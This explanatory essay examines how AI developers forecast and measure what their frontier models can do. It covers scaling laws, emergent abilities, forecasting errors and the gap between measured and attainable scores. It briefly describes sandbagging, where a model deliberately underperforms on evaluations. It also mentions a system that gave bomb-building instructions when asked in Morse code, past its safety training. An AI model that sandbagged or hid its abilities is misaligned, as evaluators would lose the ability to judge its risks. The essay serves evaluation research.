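# Staged Release and Capability Evaluation When Developers Understand Less Than Their AI Systems Can Do

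## What does it mean for developers to understand less than a system can do?

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, often learn what a model can do only after training it, and sometimes only after the public has access to it. Two practices are meant to address this problem. Capability evaluation means testing a model for particular abilities. Staged release means opening access in steps, so that the developer can learn from each step before taking the next.

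For more than a year, OpenAI researchers had given their models open problems in mathematics. After they upgraded one of the models, answers to long-standing problems began to arrive one after another in a single Slack thread. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* took this account from *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 post by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Pachocki wrote that it was "not at all clear a priori" that strong abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity would appear at the stage of improvement where they did. He expects more such abilities, and The Free Press Journal reported that he conceded OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

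This is the company's own account, and companies have reasons to describe their models as astonishing. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* reports that AI companies had deliberately used mathematics to train their models, but that progress was faster than the researchers expected.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is a clearer example. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks, and its skill in that field arose from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Anthropic researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) call its ability to turn software flaws into working attacks a "step-change" over earlier models, and one of the main reasons the company gave access to selected organisations and held back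 a general release.

### How a model comes to have abilities that nobody designed

An ordinary program follows rules that a programmer wrote. A frontier model is a network of simple numerical units, and what it does depends on its weights, which are the strengths of the connections between those units. A large model has billions or trillions of weights, and nobody sets them by hand. In pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, an algorithm feeds the model enormous quantities of text and other data, compares its predictions of what comes next with the actual data, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI written with guidance from more than 100 experts.

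That procedure doesn't specify chemistry or chess, but the text contains both, and some text is hard to continue without the relevant skill. For example, being able to multiply makes it easy to predict the characters that follow "17 × 24 =", which would otherwise seem close to random. Weights that carry out something like multiplication therefore lower the error, and training tends to keep them. The developer chose the data, the size of the network and the error to reduce, but has to investigate the finished network much as an outsider would to learn which skills its weights encode. Pachocki describes AI methods as mostly harnessing the results of this "much simpler and less interpretable process" rather than building abilities from scratch.

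After pretraining, developers adjust the weights further in post-training. They may train the model on worked examples of the behaviour they want, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that a program can check, such as a correct solution to an equation. Pachocki sees pretraining as the source of a model's abilities and the later techniques as ways of drawing them out. The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, objects that a measure of pretraining alone leaves out at least half of what matters. On either view, developers can still be surprised, because deliberately training a model in one skill can also improve another, as training in coding seems to have improved Mythos Preview's hacking.

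Most people use frontier models whose weights stay on the company's servers. They send requests through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software query the model. The company can then monitor how people use the model, restrict some uses, or end access altogether. If it publishes the weights instead, anyone can download and retrain them, and the company cannot take them back. Users also interact with more than the weights. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content filters. Testers likewise add software, called a harness, that gives a model tools, memory and instructions. The same weights can score quite differently in different harnesses.

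Developers publish their findings in a system card, which describes a model, the tests they ran on it and the risks they see. Many of those tests are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks scored in a standard way so that models can be compared. In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic (2026) reports a "striking leap" on many benchmarks over its previous frontier model, along with detailed safety evaluations. Even a long, honest system card can omit an important ability, because it covers only what somebody thought to look for.

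### Capability and propensity

Capability is what a system can do at its best, when testers prompt it well and give it suitable tools. Propensity is how likely the system is to use a capability in a given situation. Bengio and colleagues define capabilities more loosely, as what a system can do, and how competently, "in specific conditions". For safety, the favourable conditions matter most because someone determined to misuse the system will try to create them.

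A chatbot that refuses to explain how to build a bomb has shown a propensity to refuse, but it may still know how. The *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue et al., 2025), a statement of research priorities that grew out of a conference of AI scientists, cites a system that consistently gave bomb-building instructions to users who asked in Morse code. Researchers discovered this only after the system's release. The information had evidently been in the weights all along, and safety training had covered requests in ordinary language but not in Morse code.

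A model's behavior can also change while its measured ability stays about the same. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned language models (trained them a little further) to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. They still scored about as well on benchmarks as their more reliable counterparts, so a developer who checked only benchmarks would have missed the problem.

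In practice, a model's capability is hard to measure separately from its behaviour, because every capability test depends on how the model behaves during the test. Experiments have produced cases of sandbagging, in which a model performs below its ability on an evaluation. A low score may therefore reflect inability, refusal, a poor prompt or sandbagging, and evaluators cannot tell which from the score alone.

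### Predicting, measuring and explaining

"Understanding" a model can mean at least three things: predicting before training which abilities it will have, measuring those abilities once the model exists, or explaining how the model produces them. The field has no settled way of dividing these up, and Bengio and colleagues discuss the difficulties of all three together, as gaps in scientific understanding.

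Forecasting, measuring and explaining an AI system's abilities are separate tasks, and success at one guarantees little about the others. A company might extend a trend line to forecast its next model's coding score to within a point, yet be unable to explain how the model writes code. It might also carefully measure an ability that nobody predicted. The three also have different uses. A forecast gives developers time to prepare safeguards before the model exists, while a measurement can inform the decision to release it. A good explanation, if researchers had one, could apply to situations that no test has covered.

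The "understanding gap" is a general term for anything a system can do that its developers did not predict, have not measured or cannot explain. It includes latent capabilities, which are abilities in a trained model that nobody has yet drawn out.

### A notation for one task

For prediction and measurement, three numbers make the gap concrete. Take a single task, say a set of programming problems, and let

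- F be the score the developer forecast before training,
- M be the score testers measured on the finished model,
- B be the best score the same model could attain on the same problems with better elicitation, meaning better prompting, tools, computing budget and extra training.

M − F is then the surprise, and B − M is the elicitation gap. Suppose the developer forecast 20%, testers measured 45%, and the best attainable score is 60%:

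M − F = 45 − 20 = 25 percentage points

B − M = 60 − 45 = 15 percentage points

The developer knows about the 25 points as soon as the test is over, but not about the other 15. If it had decided in advance that a score of 50% calls for stronger safeguards, both its forecast and its test would have placed the model below that threshold, even though the model would be above it.

The 60% in this example is assumed, because nobody ever observes B. Any score a tester obtains is by definition another M. If a second team reaches 52% and a third reaches 58%, the developer learns that B is at least 58% (leaving aside luck on a finite set of problems), but not how much higher it is. Further elicitation experiments can raise this lower bound, but they can't establish an upper bound. B also needs a stated budget, because a tester who may retrain the model without limit is no longer testing the same model.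 Even within a budget, there are far too many combinations of prompts and tools to try them all.

Mathematics again provides real cases. In 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a geometry conjecture Paul Erdős had posed 80 years earlier. According to The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?*, a mathematician then got ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which was already on sale, to reproduce the result. OpenAI later presented solutions to ten major open problems by an internal version of Astra, its next major model, and one of its researchers wrote that his jaw had dropped ten times. But thezvi noted in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that two models already in use, OpenAI's Sol and Anthropic's Fable, had since proved one of the ten results in their ordinary chat interfaces.

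The older models, then, could have solved some of these problems, even though they had no recorded successes on them. The repeats are not quite a fair rerun, because a person who knows that a proof exists has an advantage in deciding where to point a model. They still weaken the inference from a startling result to a startling new model. The Intrinsic Perspective argues that without a control, meaning a proper attempt with the previous model, one cannot tell a new ability from a longer search or better elicitation. Some abilities that seem new may have been present in the previous model but gone unnoticed.

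The notation is limited to one task at a time. Models are strong at some hard tasks and weak at some easy ones, so a small gap in programming implies little about biology. The surprise can also be negative, when a model performs worse than expected. An ability for which nobody has written a test has no F or M, which is the situation Pachocki described for whatever comes next.

There is no corresponding score for how much of a model has been explained, because researchers have not agreed on what needs explaining or when an explanation is complete. A researcher could pick twenty behaviours and explain twelve, but the resulting 60% would depend on who picked the behaviours and what counted as an explanation. Scoring is harder still because models spread information across many units, as Bengio and colleagues point out, so researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular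 output, and the available techniques rest on major simplifying assumptions. Computer scientists cannot yet give numerical assurances about specific harmful behaviours in AI systems like the reliability figures that engineers in mature safety-critical industries can often provide.

### The evaluation gap

Even a perfect value for B would describe only performance on a test. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" to mean that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the world. The system could turn out to be more or less useful or risky than its scores suggested. The elicitation gap, by contrast, is the difference between two scores of one model on one task.

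Tests often overstate what a model can do. Its training data may have included the benchmark's questions (data contamination), in which case a high score partly reflects memory. Multiple-choice formats let models reach right answers by shortcuts. Automated marking also misses much of what makes work usable. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, an AI agent wrote code that worked but needed significant human effort on documentation, formatting and quality before it could go into a real project. In another, experienced programmers believed that AI was speeding them up on complex coding tasks when it was slowing them down by 19%. This evidence dates from before December 2025, so it concerns weaker models than the ones that produced the mathematics results above. However, a stronger model does not remove contamination or shortcuts, because they are faults of the tests.

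For dangerous abilities, the more serious error is a test that misses something. In the *Singapore Consensus*, Song and colleagues state that developers and users often discover unexpected capabilities, propensities or limitations after a system's deployment, and that current tests are "not yet sufficient to rule out" a given harmful capability or behaviour. This is not wholly independent support for the *International AI Safety Report*, because the *Consensus* builds on the report's first edition, cites it for the point about late discovery, and had the report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, on its planning committee. Its weight comes less from new data than from the breadth of agreement at a conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries.

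In 2025, several companies released new models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

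## Can a model's abilities be predicted before it is trained?

A reliable forecast of a model's abilities would give its developer months to prepare safeguards, or a reason not to train the model at all. Developers can already accurately forecast the average error a model makes in predicting text, but using that error to forecast which abilities the model will have has proved much harder.

### Scaling laws

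Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a text, the model gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss at that point is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of −ln 0.9 = 0.11, and a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69. Developers average this loss over held-out data, which is text they kept out of training. The average is called cross-entropy loss. It is also called log-perplexity, because perplexity is e raised to the power of this average. A model with a log-perplexity of 0.69 has a perplexity of 2, so it is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

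Loss falls in a regular way as developers spend more computing power on training. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) uses this formula:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is the computing power used in training, and a, b and c are constants that researchers fit to small models. The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as C grows. The last term, c, is the irreducible loss, which remains however long training continues because text is partly unpredictable, as when a novel introduces a character whose name can't be worked out from the first page.

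With the invented values a = 2, b = −0.1 and c = 0.5, and with C measured in multiples of the smallest run, the loss is 2.50 at C = 1, 2.09 at 10, 1.76 at 100, 1.50 at 1,000 and 1.30 at 10,000. Each tenfold increase in computing power removes about a fifth of the loss above 0.5. A developer who has paid for only the first few runs can fit the three constants and predict the loss of the largest run. Researchers found this pattern in data, and no theory guarantees that it continues. The curve also describes only one way of training, and a better method can shift it.

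Particular skills are hard to predict from a model's average loss. *Intuitions on language models* (Wei, 2024) describes next-word prediction on large data as "massively multi-task learning", and the average loss combines all of those tasks. Suppose that one token in 10,000 depends on multiplication, and that the loss on those tokens drops from 2.0 to 0.1 as a model learns to multiply. The average loss then falls by 1.9 ÷ 10,000 = 0.00019, too little to see on a graph. A smooth loss curve can therefore contain many sudden changes in skill, and two models with the same loss can be good at different things.

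### What OpenAI forecast for GPT-4

OpenAI wanted forecasts because GPT-4's training run was too large for extensive tuning along the way. The company needed training methods that behaved the same at small and large scale. Shortly after the run began, its researchers forecast GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power, without using any partial results from the run. The forecast was highly accurate on test text from OpenAI's internal codebase, which the researchers had kept out of the training data.

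They then tried to forecast something closer to an ability. HumanEval is a set of problems that ask a model to write short Python functions. For a selection of these problems, the researchers found an approximate relationship with computing power:

−(average of log pass rate) = αC^(−k)

The pass rate is the share of a model's attempts that succeed, and α and k are positive constants. OpenAI recorded its forecasts before training finished, using models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate. The other five forecasts were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

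This was a success, but it depended on small models that already had a little of the ability. A pass rate close to zero is difficult or impossible to estimate, so OpenAI kept only problems that every model in the comparison had solved at least once, given many attempts. If small models never succeed at a task, developers have no trend to extend. The report's forecasts also don't cover the simulated bar exam, on which GPT-3.5 scored in the bottom tenth of test takers and GPT-4 scored in the top tenth without any specific training for it.

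On some tasks, extrapolating from smaller models even predicted the wrong direction of change. Researchers call it inverse scaling when larger models do worse on a task. One such task, Hindsight Neglect, asks whether a person was right to take a bet. For example, a bet with a 90% chance of winning $100 and a 10% chance of losing $50 has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50 = $85, so taking it was right even if the person then lost. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the prompt first shows the model several solved examples in which good bets always won and bad bets always lost. These examples fit both the correct rule, judging a bet by its expected value, and the wrong rule, judging it by its outcome. Larger models had followed the wrong rule more often. GPT-4 reversed the decline, although extending the earlier trend would have predicted that it would do badly. OpenAI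 gave this as an example of a capability that remains hard to predict.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. On some arithmetic tasks, for instance, scores stayed near zero across a wide range of model sizes and then rose sharply. If many abilities behave like this, a developer could test every small model in a series, find no dangerous abilities, and still have one appear in the next larger model.

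Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. An exact-match test gives no credit for an answer that is nearly right. Suppose that an answer has 10 tokens, that all of them must be right, and that the model has the same independent chance of getting each one right. The chance of a perfect answer is then the chance for one token multiplied by itself ten times:

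| Accuracy on each token | Calculation | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.80^10 | 11% |
| 90% | 0.90^10 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.95^10 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.99^10 | 90% |

Accuracy on each token rises by 19 percentage points from the first row to the last, while the exact-match score rises by about 80. The length of the answer also matters. If an answer has 100 tokens, a model with 95% accuracy on each token gets the whole answer right less than 1% of the time, and a model with 99% accuracy does so 37% of the time. On a graph of exact-match scores, the model would seem to go suddenly from hardly being able to do the task to being able to do it, although it had been improving all along.

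*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) combines this multiplication with a scaling law. If the loss on every token of the right answer falls towards zero at the same rate as the model grows, the chance of a fully correct answer is roughly

exp(−cN^(−α))

where N is the size of the model, α sets how quickly it improves, and c adds up the difficulty of all the tokens. This has the same form as the relationship OpenAI found on HumanEval. With the invented values c = 10 and α = 0.5, the chance of success is 0.005% at N = 1, 4% at 10, 37% at 100 and 73% at 1,000. The percentages seem to jump, but their negative logarithms are 10, 3.2, 1 and 0.32, so they shrink by the same factor at every step.

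Forecasters can use that regularity if they run enough attempts. At a success rate of 0.005%, a model that tries a problem 100 times will almost certainly score zero. If it tries 100,000 times, it will succeed about five times on average, enough for a rough first point on a trend line. The approach needs answers that a program can check easily. It is harder to use on tasks that take days or require laboratory work.

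The two positions are more compatible than they sound. Wei and colleagues described how scores changed on the tests in use, while Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a different score often reveals steady progress. For safety, the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters. An attack on a computer system may need every step to work, so steady improvement in each step could still produce a fairly sudden change in what attackers can do. Schaeffer's argument gives developers a better chance of predicting that change, but it doesn't make the change less important.

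The arithmetic applies only to tasks that somebody has already chosen to track, and it assumes that errors are independent. A model that detects and corrects its own mistakes breaks that assumption, and might become reliable on long tasks sooner than the multiplication implies.

Multiple-choice tests are harder to forecast because the score depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose the probability of the right answer rises from 30% to 35%, while the probability of one wrong answer rises from 25% to 40%. The model's loss on the right answer has improved, but it now picks the wrong option. Forecasting the score would therefore require predicting the probability of every option.

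### OpenAI's log-perplexity series

In November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which Pachocki gave the log-perplexity of the company's pretrained models since GPT-3.5 and matched particular values with abilities. Companies normally keep such figures private. The table also includes two later points in the series, taken from the Free Press Journal's account of the post.

| Log-perplexity | Model | Abilities OpenAI associates with it |
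|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 | GPT-4 | productive use of step-by-step reasoning |
| below 0.8 | later models | new abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity |
| about 0.76 | an upgraded model | answers to long-standing mathematical problems |
| about 0.68 to 0.7 | future models | further abilities, not yet known |

These small differences compound over a passage of text. Assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a fall from 0.99 to 0.76 raises the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct next token from 37% to 47%. This makes a ten-token passage about ten times more probable and a hundred-token passage about ten billion times more probable.

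Pachocki argues that this measure lasts longer than benchmarks. Most modern tests would make little sense for GPT-2, and GPT-4 had largely mastered the tests of GPT-2's time, but both models predict text, so the measure applies to both. He also wants developers to agree on common limits based partly on this measure. That proposal depends on how well the measure tracks ability.

The series is weak as a forecast of particular abilities. OpenAI matched the abilities with the values after the fact, and Pachocki says the match was not obvious beforehand. thezvi quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which capabilities would arrive at which value. The one statement about the future, for the range from 0.68 to 0.7, doesn't specify an ability, so almost any discovery would fit it. Developers can still use it as a warning of roughly when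 to look harder for new abilities, though not which ones to look for.

The data behind the series are narrow. According to the Hindustan Times, OpenAI measures its models on a fixed, held-out snapshot of company code. The Free Press Journal reports that Pachocki chose this measure because the company relies on it most, and that he concedes predicting code is weak evidence of how capable GPT-2 and GPT-3 were in general. thezvi reports that OpenAI admits the amount of held-out data is small, and that Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, worries that the graph's shape is an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubts this but considers it possible.

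A change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, could plausibly produce such an artefact. OpenAI changed its tokenizer with GPT-4o, and thezvi mentions a concern that the series may not correct for this. Suppose a model's total loss on a file of code is 200. If the tokenizer cuts the file into 250 tokens, the average loss per token is 0.80. If a new tokenizer cuts it into 220 longer tokens, the average is 0.91, although the model predicts the file exactly as well as before. Without a correction, such a change would make later models look worse than they are.

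A more serious problem for anyone using loss as a predictor is that it hardly moved for a long stretch. As thezvi reads the graph, loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and from the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 also have similar scores, as he reads them. Yet a mathematician used ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to reproduce the disproof of Erdős's conjecture, while Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says GPT-4.5 was widely seen as disappointing. Transformer also reports the research organisation Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-5 used less computing power for pretraining than its predecessor.

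Pachocki acknowledges the problem. Mint's *Explained* quotes him as writing that step-by-step reasoning "does not reduce perplexity", although it greatly increases what a model can do. This fits his view that later training draws out abilities a model gained in pretraining. GPT-4, for example, could already make some use of written reasoning, which led OpenAI to develop it further. He may be right, but this makes loss less useful to a developer who wants to predict how a finished product will perform. Someone who knew in 2023 that a model's loss would still be about 0.91 at the end of 2025 would have badly underestimated what that model could do.

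Comparing perplexity scores between companies is harder still, because they train and test on different data and use different tokenizers. The Hindustan Times found no comparable figures from other developers. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief does not consider the companies' scores directly comparable, and that Google DeepMind researchers say a low score does not prove accuracy.

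The floor, the irreducible loss c in the scaling law, is also unknown. A fall in loss from 0.8 to 0.7 would remove half of the loss that training can remove if the floor were 0.6, but only a fifth if it were 0.3. Pachocki expects smaller improvements in loss to bring larger gains in ability as models approach the floor.

Developers also can't be sure when loss will reach a given value. The Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI's loss curve fell much faster in 2026. The company attributes this mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly to automation. Pachocki thinks AI-driven research could bring many fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. Scaling laws fitted to the old methods would then predict the wrong loss, even before researchers tried to infer abilities from it.

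### Forecast error as a measure of the gap

People can forecast a future model's scores on particular tests and later compare the forecasts with the results, even though no one can list the model's abilities from its loss. The forecast error is the surprise, M − F, defined above. Across many tests, the surprise roughly measures how well the forecasters understood where the technology was going.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly asks AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, and superforecasters (people with an exceptional forecasting record) to predict what future AI models will be able to do. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, a survey in November and December 2025 asked about LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best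 model to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was found to have already reached 33%, so the 2026 forecast was too low by at least 19 percentage points.

GPT-5.2 is also the model whose loss, on thezvi's reading, was close to GPT-4's. Loss would have been no help to the panel here.

The test was too small to measure the size of the miss precisely. A comment beneath the institute's post points out that it had only 15 problems, so a score of 33% means five correct answers. When the panel made its forecasts, each of the four leading models had solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. Each problem is worth almost 7 points, and chance alone could easily move a score by 10 or more. But the direction of the miss matches an earlier result. In a September 2025 paper, the institute found that experts and superforecasters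 had also underestimated progress on three other benchmarks, in mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* also reports forecasts of the 80% time horizon published by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. This is the length of software task that a model completes with 80% success, measured by how long a human expert would need. The median expert gave a 50% chance that a model would reach eight hours by 2030. The median superforecaster gave the same chance by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037. All three dates are still in the future, so the only error that could have appeared so far is a forecast that was too late.

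Forecasters don't always underestimate AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares 2025 results with the median forecasts of 421 people, most of whom had some experience in AI and expected rapid progress.

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result | Surprise (M − F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 points |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 points |
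| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 points |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% | +20 points |

The signed errors in this table average about +6.6 points, which would suggest a modest tendency to underestimate. The absolute errors average about 10 points, which is a better guide to how far off a typical forecast was. On a fifth benchmark, RE-Bench, which tests machine-learning research and doesn't use percentages, the forecast was 1.1 and the result was 1.13.

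The largest forecasting error was in cybersecurity, one of the fields where a surprise can do the most harm. Epoch AI suspects, based on the reasons respondents gave, that some failed to extend the existing trend and others expected companies to avoid reporting high scores that might attract scrutiny. Errors in forecasting published scores can therefore come from misjudging companies' behaviour as well as models' abilities.

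### Calibration and the need to record forecasts first

A single best guess also doesn't show how sure the forecaster was. If the result turns out to be much higher, someone who said 14% but thought 40% quite possible made a smaller mistake than someone who said 14% and ruled out anything above 20%. Forecasters can show their uncertainty by giving a range or a probability. Researchers can then check whether the forecasters are well calibrated, meaning that about 30% of the events they give a 30% chance actually happen. For a developer deciding whether to prepare safeguards, an honest estimate of a 30% chance that a dangerous ability will appear is far more useful than a confident prediction that it won't.

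In the survey that Epoch AI analysed, respondents forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for models' ability to act on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three ratings.

One common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where 1 means that the event happened and 0 that it did not. Lower is better:

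(0.40² + 0.35² + 0.70²) ÷ 3 = 0.26

Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The forecasts did poorly, but three questions are too few to judge calibration. If the events were independent and the forecasts exactly right, all three would happen about 12% of the time. The reasons for the 30% forecast are more informative than its score. Many respondents did not expect models to give non-experts meaningful help in creating such threats, but Epoch AI judges that GPT-5.2 seems to have met that standard.

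Forecasting a model's abilities works only if forecasters write down their predictions before they see the results. Afterwards, they can easily choose a trend line, benchmark or subset of problems that makes the outcome look expected, and forget the forecasts that failed. The exact date of a forecast also matters. During the 2025 survey, results from OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score on FrontierMath from 2% to 24%, so a forecast of 40% was much bolder before that news than after it.

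OpenAI recorded its HumanEval forecasts for GPT-4 before training ended, but published them in the same report as the results, so outsiders have to trust its account of the timing. It also withheld the model's size and the computing power used to train it, so they cannot redo the forecast calculations.

Public surveys, by contrast, have dates that are easy to verify, but they measure what outsiders expected. A company with access to loss curves and early test results might have foreseen the Cybench score or been just as surprised. In 2023 OpenAI said it planned to register predictions for various capabilities before large training runs began, and hoped this would become a common goal in the field. For a model expected to reach a log-perplexity of 0.7, such a prediction could include a cybersecurity test, the tools and number of attempts allowed, and a range of scores and its probability.

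## How far do test scores fall short of what a finished system can do?

Forecasters check their predictions against measured scores, but a measured score depends on the tester as well as the model. The elicitation gap between the measured score M and the best attainable score B can be large. In one case, adding a sentence to the prompt more than quadrupled a model's score on a set of arithmetic problems. In September 2026, changing the harness raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a set of puzzle games from 62.7% to 99.9%.

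### Why a score is a lower bound

M is only a lower bound on B, because a failed test may just mean that the tester prompted the model badly. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs. It *possesses* the capability if it would exhibit it under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't itself supply the capability. If the task is to translate single French words into English, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but it couldn't include a French–English dictionary.

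One successful prompt can show that a model has a capability, but failed prompts can't prove that it lacks one, because an untried prompt might work. Greenblatt and colleagues call a capability "hidden" from a developer or auditor if a prompt that elicits it exists but that person doesn't know the prompt. A capability can therefore be hidden from a company even when one of its customers knows how to elicit it.

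Their definition covers only what prompts can bring out. Someone who can download a model's weights can also retrain it, and many users can give a model tools. B is broader, and its size depends on which of these methods a tester allows.

### What each means of elicitation can add

The easiest way to raise a finished model's score is to change the wording of the prompt. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) tested text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. They started the model's answer with "Let's think step by step", let it continue, and then gave it back its own reasoning and asked for the final answer. With the same weights, the score rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems that take several steps, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a harder set of school mathematics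 problems. A plausible reason is that a model can use an intermediate result once it has written it down.

The sentence didn't always help. Scores fell from 72.2% to 69.6% on AddSub, whose problems don't need several steps, and from 68.8% to 64.6% on a test of common sense. Some of the biggest gains were also partly due to a low starting score. One task asks whether a coin is still heads up after four people have each flipped it or left it alone. Without the sentence, the model scored 12.8%, far below the 50% expected from guessing yes or no. It scored 53.8% when the researchers changed only the phrase that requested the final answer, so the lower score probably reflects trouble with the form of the answer more than trouble with the coin problem itself.

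*Discovery lag* is the time between a model's release and the discovery of an ability it already had. Kojima and colleagues ran most of their tests on OpenAI's models in April and May 2022 through the company's ordinary API, so any customer could have typed the same prompt. The lag has no single end date in this case, because other researchers had already shown that solved examples with written-out reasoning had a similar effect. An average lag over known cases will also tend to be too short, because it leaves out abilities that nobody has found yet.

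Solved examples in the prompt show a model what kind of answer to give. Kojima and colleagues compared several ways of using them, and also tried the added sentence on Google's PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights:

| Model and method | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002, question only | 17.7% | 10.4% |
| with 2 solved examples, answers only | 33.7% | 15.6% |
| with 8 solved examples, answers only | 33.8% | 15.6% |
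| with the added sentence | 78.7% | 40.7% |
| with 8 solved examples, reasoning written out | 93.0% | 48.7% |
| PaLM, question only | 25.5% | 12.5% |
| with the added sentence | 66.1% | 43.0% |
| with the added sentence and repeated attempts | 89.0% | 70.1% |

In the last row, the model worked through each problem several times and the researchers counted its most common answer. This helps when right answers agree with each other and wrong ones scatter. Repeated attempts help even more when someone can check the answers. If a model has probability p of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

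1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 5% chance of succeeding on each independent attempt, it has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 99% chance in a hundred. Its expected score on a benchmark that allows one attempt would be 5%. For someone trying to break into a computer, who knows at once when an attempt has worked, the 99% may be the relevant number. Real attempts aren't fully independent, though, and a model that lacks a necessary fact will fail every time.

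Tools let a model do well at tasks it does badly in text alone. A language model is prone to errors when multiplying two ten-digit numbers, but it can write a short program that multiplies them perfectly. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of publicly ranked harnesses on 89 tasks at a computer terminal. Pass rates for the same model ranged from 20% to 80% depending on the harness.

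Testers can also give a model more computing power for each answer. Reasoning models usually have an effort setting, which controls how much they write before they respond. Returns typically diminish as effort increases. On the *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* from ARC Prize, which produces a well-known series of reasoning tests, scores tend to level off with more thinking time.

Fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights, is often powerful but not always the best choice. In the comparison by Kojima and colleagues, a fine-tuned version of GPT-3 scored 33% on GSM8K, less than text-davinci-002 scored with one sentence added to its prompt. Adding a verifier, a model trained to judge answers, raised the fine-tuned model's score to 55%. Fine-tuning also makes results harder to interpret, because a large enough training run can teach a model something new. If a score rises after training on 10,000 examples,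 the tester may not know whether the model already had the ability or learned it from those examples.

The relative size of these gains depends on the task. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) cites a 2024 study by METR as showing that differences in elicitation mattered much more than differences between model versions on certain tasks that models carry out on their own over many steps. Evaluators can't turn this result into a fixed correction to their scores, because the tasks were all of one kind and companies have since built much more reasoning and tool use into the models they sell.

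Several weak settings can also compound. If each of nine settings independently reduces a model's performance by 10%, about 39% of the performance remains (0.9^9 ≈ 0.39). Gringras and Salahshoor work through a case on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, in which nine downgrades reduce Claude Opus 4.6's score from 80.8% to 9.9%. Their case is more an illustration than a measurement, because they estimated six of the nine effects from the nearest available comparisons, and the other three also involve a change of model.

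### Hiding an ability on purpose

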